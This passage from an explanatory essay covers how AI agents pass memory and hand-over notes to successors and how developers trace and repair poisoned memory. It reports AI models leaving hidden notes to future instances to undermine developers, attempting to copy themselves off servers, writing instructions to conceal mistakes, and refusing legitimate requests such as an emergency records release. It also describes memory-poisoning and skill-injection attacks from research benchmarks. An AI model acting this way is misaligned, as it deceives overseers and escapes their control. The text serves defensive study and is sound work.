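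OpenAI names messages between agents as one of three causes, along with impossible tasks and the models' persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, but these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. As in the experiment, agents that could not reach a goal themselves left material for others. However, these agents already shared the goal of passing the test, so they inherited mainly methods and assignments. Many also ran at the same time, which made them more like colleagues than successors. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its figures cannot show what the same agents would have done without it.

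OpenAI does not consider communication between agents a problem in itself. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and the agents on the board often exchanged ordinary technical help. Towards the end of the period, after one agent had accidentally posted in another's name, at least 19 agents published keys so that others could verify which agent had sent a message. The keys could not show whether anyone at OpenAI had approved a request.

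### Notes to future instances in 2025

Concern about such notes predates both cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report on pre-release tests, included findings by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI models. According to a passage quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, Apollo found instances of the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions.

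Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 with instructions that invited this kind of reasoning, and the card describes the attempts as unlikely to have worked in practice. The finding therefore shows that an early version of one model could write such notes when encouraged, but not that the released model did so or that a later instance would have obeyed them.

According to another passage, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers once it believed it had already begun one. Anthropic interpreted this as the model deferring too much to a user who, in these cases, was "a past instance of itself". The same interpretation fits the successors that acted at unsuitable moments in the 2026 experiment.

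More recent reports often concern a single long run. When a conversation grows too long, an agent may condense it into a summary and continue from that. Das and colleagues cite OpenAI reports of models that wrote unauthorised instructions into these summaries, including instructions to conceal mistakes. They also cite a report from the UK's AI Security Institute of misaligned goals that lasted through several summaries. The intended reader is not always clear. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post about one such news report, asks whether "future versions" of the agent meant the same agent later in its run or other agents.

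### Evidence and orders

A hand-over note can contain evidence, orders or both. Evidence is a claim about the world, such as how long a test took or which error appeared. A successor can check it, weigh it against other evidence and use it for its own task. An order should count only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. A predecessor was authorised only to do the task it was given, and only until that task ended, so it can't use its notes to give a successor a new job.

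Das and colleagues suggest training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider. They also propose that software check, before an agent acts, whether the agent's current task justifies the action. They did not test either idea in their experiment.

Two scenarios show why authority and scope matter. In one, a coding agent destroyed a colleague's parked work by closing it as out of date. A note presented this as settled team practice, but no project document contained such a rule. In the other, an assistant had a rule against ordering peanut dishes for meetings its user attended. It applied the rule to a customer lunch she was not attending, and refused an order she had given in writing.

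Here is a harmless pair of notes. An agent has been working on the refund tests and prefers a newer testing tool, but only agents with access to the project settings can change the tool. It could write:

"Switch to the new testing tool as soon as you can change the project settings. Do the same in any other project that still uses the old one."

Or it could write:

"On 3 March, with version 4.2, I ran the refund tests three times with each tool. The old tool took about nine minutes and the new one about four. I did not try the other tests. Nobody has asked for a change, and Priya decides on project settings. Repeat the timings after version 5."

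| Question | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the change? | Nobody is named | Nobody yet, and Priya would have to |
| Where does it apply? | Every project with the old tool | The refund tests in this program |
| When does it expire? | Never | When version 5 arrives |
| Does it give evidence or orders? | An order without reasons | Measurements that a successor can repeat |

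Suppose the developer now gives a successor access to the settings so that it can correct a misspelt folder name. If the successor follows the first note, it will also replace the testing tool, and Priya may find out only when something stops working. If it follows the second note, it will correct only the folder name. If Priya later asks why the tests are slow, the successor can give her the timings and offer to measure them again.

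Some orders belong in a hand-over. If a user asked for tests of six functions and the agent finished four, the successor should write the other two. The note should attribute the request to the user and link to the original message so that the successor can confirm it. A developer's standing rule needs the same attribution and link. Without the link, a successor cannot tell the developer's rule from a predecessor's preference.

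An order not to act deserves the same questions as an order to act. In another scenario, a hospital agent refused to release an unconscious patient's records to an emergency doctor, although the doctor had passed every identity check. The agent's predecessor had passed on a general distrust of such requests.

Evidence can be one-sided too. The agent that prefers the new testing tool might leave out a test that the tool cannot run, so the successor should look for missing cases before it recommends a change.

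The most useful warning sign is a request for something that the predecessor was not allowed to do. Such a request is sometimes innocent, for example when a task needed a second stage. But the successor received its wider permissions for its own task, and having them does not mean that anyone approved the predecessor's request. If the current task does not require the action and the user has not asked for it, the successor should check with the person in charge before taking it.

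## Testing an inherited memory and repairing it

A successor can question a single note, but the developer is responsible for the whole store. When an entry turns out to be harmful, the developer needs to know where it came from, what later agents wrote from it and what the store looked like before. Much of this information disappears unless the software saves it at the time, so the work begins before anything has gone wrong:

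1. Record the provenance of each entry when an agent writes it.
2. Keep the original records and dated versions of the store.
3. Test the memory before handing it to a successor.
4. Watch what the successor retrieves and does.
5. When something goes wrong, trace it to an entry.
6. Remove or rebuild everything that agents derived from that entry.
7. Test again.

### Recording where an entry came from

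A provenance record should list the agent and model that wrote the entry, the date, the task, and the entry's parents, which are the records and older entries it was based on. The parents matter most for a repair and are the hardest part to record correctly, because a model that has read fifty messages cannot reliably identify which of them influenced its summary.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) compares two ways of choosing a new entry's parents. One lists the three items most similar to the entry. The other, called the sound rule, lists everything in the model's prompt when it wrote the entry, including old memories the software had retrieved. The sound rule doesn't require knowing how the model thinks. A message can influence an entry only if the model read the message or something derived from it, so an entry without that message among its ancestors cannot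 contain anything learned from it. The model might still know the same fact from its training or from another message.

They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations, had a model write memories of the conversations, and then erased the messages containing the secrets. If they erased nothing else, an attacker with access to the store could still recover 67 of the secrets, or at least what they were about, from the model's summaries and notes. When they also erased the memories derived from those messages, the similarity rule left traces of 13 secrets and the sound rule left none.

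Small gaps in the provenance record make a repair much less effective. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deleted provenance links at random and then tried to withdraw every entry affected by a bad source.

| Links missing | Affected entries that agents could still use |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

These figures are roughly what one would expect if finding each affected entry required about 19 links to all be present. If 1% of links are missing, the chance that at least one of the 19 is missing is 1 − 0.99<sup>19</sup>, or about 17%. Software should therefore record the links automatically. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that a system which condenses its memories without recording their sources has already destroyed the links that a later deletion would need to follow.

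Dated versions provide a second way to trace changes to a memory. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that never changes a stored version of a memory. A movable label marks the current version, and ordinary searches skip the old ones. By comparing the store before and after a given session, a developer can see which entries changed, even if their provenance is incomplete. The raw episodes are also worth keeping, because a model can use that record of what happened to rewrite a bad lesson.

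### Comparing three successors

The most informative test before a hand-over is to run the successor on the same tasks with the inherited memory, with no memory and with a clean memory, keeping the model, instructions and tools the same. The clean memory should cover the same subjects at about the same length, but consist of entries that someone has checked or rebuilt from checked records. Each run needs its own copy of the memory so that notes from early runs don't influence later ones.

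Suppose the results were as follows:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% |
| Inherited | 72% | 5% |
| Clean | 73% | 2% |

The first two rows show that the inherited memory makes the agent both more useful and less safe. The fault probably lies in particular entries, because the clean memory in the third row brings the same benefit without the extra unsafe actions. It is therefore unlikely that these actions are an unavoidable result of the agent getting further with a task and having more opportunities to do harm. If the clean memory had also led to unsafe actions in 5% of runs, the cause could be the use of memory itself or a mistake that both memories share.

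The developer needs many runs to be confident in a difference this small. If the true failure rates are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of runs with each memory is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference in either direction (5% two-sided significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size (80% power). For rates of 2% and 5%,

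n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585.

All three arms together take 1,755 runs, or about 290 hours of agent time at ten minutes each. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Failure rate with the clean memory | Failure rate with the inherited memory | Runs with each memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |
| 2% | 5% | about 585 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,820 |

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer reaches 585 runs by repeating ten tasks, the result will be precise for those tasks but may not generalize to others, so using many different tasks is better. The developer should also choose the main comparison in advance, because making several comparisons raises the chance of a false alarm.

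### What the tests miss

Reading the entries is a cheaper test, but it easily misses rare faults. If a share w of the entries is bad and someone reads a random sample of n, the chance that the sample contains no bad entries is

(1 − w)<sup>n</sup>.

With w = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. If only one entry in a thousand is bad, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none, and the reader would need to sample about 3,000 entries to bring that down to 5%. These figures hold only if the reader recognises every bad entry. If the reader recognises only half of them, the chance of finding none when w = 1% and n = 300 rises from 5% to 22%.

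Tests that run the agent can miss rare situations in the same way. A fault that appears in one task out of 10,000 has only a 6% chance of showing up in 585 runs. The fault in the certificate note would never show up in ordinary tests, so the developer has to stage the dangerous situation with a server that impersonates the payment company.

| Test | What it can find | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
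| Reading a random sample of entries | Common mistakes that are visible in the text | Very rare entries, and harm that comes from several entries together |
| Comparing three successors on ordinary tasks | Frequent changes in behaviour | Faults that appear only in rare situations, and mistakes in the clean memory too |
| Staging a dangerous situation | Known dangers, however rare in practice | Dangers that nobody thought of |
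| Watching the successor at work | Faults that real tasks bring out | Harm that leaves no trace in the logs or appears much later |

### Watching the successor across generations

The developer should log which entries the successor retrieves, which version of each, and what the successor does next. Software can also check entries as they are used. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a small model that gives each retrieved memory four risk scores before the agent acts. The highest score is treated as the memory's overall risk.

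Slow decline is harder to notice than a sudden failure. Lin and colleagues give the example of agents whose compliance with safety rules falls by 1% in each generation, which adds up to a loss of about 40% after fifty generations. Comparing each generation only with the previous one is a poor way to detect this. If 99% of runs are safe in the first generation and 98% in the second, detecting the difference takes about 2,350 runs of each. By the tenth generation, only about 90% of runs are safe, and detecting the difference from the first generation takes only about 100 runs of each. Developers should therefore keep an early, well-tested memory as a fixed baseline for later generations.

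Lin and colleagues set out four requirements for defending agents that modify themselves:

- Monitor safety across generations.
- Keep essential safety rules outside anything that the agents can change.
- Record every change, so that someone can later trace a loss of safety to its cause.
- Protect every route by which material can enter.

They propose all four but test none of them as a defence. Their experiment supports a narrower point about the last one. They tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an agent framework that turns its experience into skills automatically, and on OpenClaw, which puts new skills in a queue for the user to approve. Hermes has a security scanner, but it does not check skills the agent writes itself, and all 40 attacks left a lasting skill through that route. When the attacks came through the route it does check, the scanner blocked only one.

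OpenClaw's queue held back all 40 attacks, but this shows only that nothing was saved without approval. The researchers did not test whether users would recognise the attacks and refuse them, and the queue would not protect a user who approves everything. The paper's conclusion says the Hermes scanner blocked five out of eight attacks, which does not match the result of one in 40.

### Following planted text through five memory systems

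*MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues' test of memory poisoning, gives the clearest evidence of what a repair would have to remove. It contains 155 series of tasks, each 3 to 60 sessions long. In 93 of them, the agent does one kind of work, such as banking or travel. Another 31 mix four kinds, and the last 31 repeat the mixed series with the agent's memory already full of ordinary conversations.

The researchers identified the original planted entries by comparing the store before and after the session in which the agent read the malicious instruction. They counted any other entry that later contained the instruction as derived, whether an agent had created it or the software had rewritten an older one. A language model judged whether an entry contained the instruction, including paraphrased or partial versions. When saving a session, the researchers left out the memories that the agent had retrieved,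 so old entries could not be copied directly into new ones.

They sorted the sessions that retrieved planted content by whether each session retrieved only original entries, only derived ones, or both. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna with planted text that an automatic method had made more effective.

| Memory system | Only original entries | Only derived entries | Both | Later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted |
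|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37% | 13% | 50% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 63% | 18% | 20% | 9% |
| Letta | 46% | 1% | 53% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 54% | 4% | 42% | 21% |
| Memora | 48% | 12% | 40% | 30% |

Yang and colleagues did not test deletion or any other defence, but their figures suggest that if a developer had deleted only the original entries from A-MEM, the agent would still have retrieved a derived copy in 63% of the sessions that retrieved planted content. The true figure could be higher, because A-MEM shows only five notes at a time and a derived copy might take the place of a deleted original. But deleting the originals soon after the attack would have prevented some of the copies.

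With the simpler attack text, only 1% to 8% of these sessions retrieved derived entries without an original. A developer investigating one of these sessions would therefore usually find an original entry, and might wrongly conclude that deleting it had solved the problem.

The safest place for a developer to check an inherited memory is the final prompt, which contains everything the agent reads. In one run, Graphiti stored the full instruction but gave the agent a set of facts that omitted it. In a run with Memora, the search did not select the planted record, but the software added it to the prompt because a harmless fact linked to it.

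Models also respond differently to the same material. With Letta, agents running on GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved planted content in every later session but carried out the instruction in only 15% of them. Agents on GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved it in 72% of sessions and carried it out in 46%. A developer who switches models should therefore repeat the tests, even if the memory has not changed.

### Tracing a fault to an entry

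*MemTrace* (2026) explains that these faults are hard to trace because the cause may lie in a much earlier session, among a large amount of unrelated history. The retrieval log narrows the search to the entries in the agent's prompt when it failed. The developer can then rerun the task, removing one suspect entry at a time, to see whether the failure disappears. *MemAudit* (2026) combines this kind of comparison with a search for entries that look out of place in the store, and ranks the suspects for removal. In its tests on question answering and a longer interactive task, removing the highest-ranked entries made attacks succeed much less often.

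Removing one entry at a time can fail to identify the cause of a behavior when the store contains copies. If the agent has read two notes that both recommend turning off the certificate check, it may still turn off the check when either one is removed, so neither note appears to be the cause. In *MemoryDojo*, 20% to 53% of the sessions that retrieved the stronger planted text retrieved both an original and a derived entry. The developer should use the provenance links to find related entries and remove them together.

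### What each repair loses

| Repair | What the developer loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the entry | Very little | Everything that agents derived from the old wording |
| Deleting the entry and its derivatives | Useful material that the derivatives also contained | Derivatives with missing links, and copies outside the store |
| Returning to an earlier version | Everything that agents have learned since then | Bad entries older than that version |
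| Starting afresh | The whole memory | The model's own tendency to make the same mistake |
| Retraining the model | Computing time, and whatever was useful in the excluded data | Bad notes that are still in the store |

Of the possible repairs, correcting an entry preserves the most information. *DriftGuard* includes a prompt for a model to remove unsafe instructions from a memory while keeping its useful facts and procedures. Because this rewrites the memory again, it is safer to work from the original episode.

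The cost of deleting derivatives depends on how much the model read when it wrote each one. If the developer removes a random share p of the source messages, an entry based on f messages survives with probability

(1 − p)<sup>f</sup>.

Memory is much easier to repair when it is stored as small notes, because removing a message then loses far fewer of the memories derived from it. Ameur and colleagues removed 1% of the messages and lost 3.8% of the derived memories when the model had written each note from four consecutive messages. They lost 73.0% when it had summarised whole sessions with earlier summaries in view.

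Much of the loss can be repaired if the original messages still exist. After the 1% deletion, the score of the agent with session summaries on questions about the remaining material fell from 27.8 to 13.8. The score measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. When the model rewrote the lost memories from the surviving messages, the score rose back to 27.9.

Some systems delete less. *Stashbird* (2026) removes a fact only when no remaining episode supports it, and hides the affected summaries until a model has rewritten them. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) likewise separates entries that depend only on the deleted source from those with other sources. This preserves more of the memory, but it is safe only if the remaining sources are independent. Otherwise, two copies of the same mistake can both stay in the store because each counts as support for the other.

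Zhao and colleagues propose withdrawing every affected entry first, then rebuilding what they can and returning only the entries that pass a set of checks. The six existing memory systems they compared this with left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected entries in use after a source had changed. Their own method left none, which its design guarantees as long as the provenance is complete. The low rate of repair is the more useful finding. Of the entries that seemed repairable, 22% to 45% returned to use on tool-use tasks, and 5% to 33% on longer tasks. Trying to rebuild everything did only slightly better.

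Checking only the format of the rebuilt entries gave a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only their effect on tasks gave a rate of 29.8%. Using all the checks together reduced it to zero.

Restoring an earlier version of the memory is quick and doesn't require a complete record of where each entry came from, but the developer must know when the fault entered. Starting with an empty memory removes that requirement but discards everything the agents had stored. The fault may still return, as it did when OpenAI's agents rebuilt their erased message board.

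Retraining is necessary only when the bad lesson has reached a model's weights. Zhao and colleagues compared full retraining with unlearning, which adjusts the weights to suppress particular training data. Full retraining suppressed 91.8% of what the model was supposed to forget. An unlearning method called LUNE suppressed 86.4%, and full retraining took 8.4 times as much computing. Neither method removes bad notes from the memory store. When the researchers repaired only the weights, 83.4% of the agent's later actions still relied on invalid information. When they repaired only the store, that share fell to zero, but the model had forgotten just 12.5% of the material. If agents have both read a bad note and been trained on it, the developer has to repair the store and the weights.

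The reason for deleting an entry determines what the developer may keep after a repair. If the entry contained personal data that someone asked the company to erase, the developer must delete every copy. If it was only mistaken, the developer can keep the old version marked as superseded, as Cuadros and colleagues recommend, but agents should not retrieve it in ordinary work.

### A wrong lesson and its three descendants

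Suppose the certificate note has been in a shop's memory store for two months, and agents have written two more lessons based on it and built a skill on one of them.

| Entry | Date | Content | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson A | 3 March | "If a connection fails, turn off the certificate check." | Session 112 |
| Lesson B | 20 March | "The delivery company's server is often busy. Wait ten seconds and reconnect with the certificate check off." | Lesson A and session 140 |
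| Lesson C | 2 April | "Turn off the certificate check before retrying a failed payment." | Lesson A |
| Skill D | 9 April | A function that waits ten seconds and reconnects with the check off | Lesson B |

On 4 May the developer sets up a server that impersonates the delivery company and asks a successor to write a program that books a delivery. The program connects to the fake server and sends it a customer's address. According to the log, the successor had loaded skill D but none of the three lessons. The developer repeats the test without skill D, and the program refuses the connection.

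The provenance links lead from skill D back to lesson B, which links to lesson A and session 140. Lesson A links to session 112. The record of session 112 is accurate, and the agent introduced the mistake when it left the local test server out of lesson A.

The developer then follows the links forward from lesson A and finds lesson C, which has not yet done any harm because no payment has failed since 2 April. Deleting only lesson A would have left lesson C in place and would not have changed the test result, since the successor never read lesson A.

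The developer withdraws all four entries at once, so that no agent can use them during the repair, and then deals with them in order:

- Lesson A: a model rewrites it from session 112. The new text is "The test server on this machine has a home-made certificate. Set the tests to trust that one certificate, and leave the check on everywhere else."
- Lesson B: the record of session 140 shows that the server had reported being busy and that waiting solved the problem. The new lesson keeps the ten-second wait and leaves out the certificate check.
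- Lesson C: the developer deletes it, because it has no support apart from lesson A.
- Skill D: an agent rebuilds it from the new lesson B, with the check on.

Returning to the version of 2 March would also have removed all four entries, but the shop would have lost everything else its agents had learned in two months. Neither repair changes code that agents have already written, so the developer searches the shop's programs for the old function, finds it in two of them and replaces it.

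The developer then repeats the impersonation test with the repaired memory, with no memory and with a saved copy of the faulty one. The faulty memory should still fail, which would confirm that the test can detect the problem. Twenty runs of the repaired memory without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that its true failure rate is below about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 such runs. A second test has to stage a failed payment, because lesson C would have done harm only in that situation. Finally, the developer runs some ordinary deliveries to check that the rebuilt skill still connects when the server is genuine but busy.
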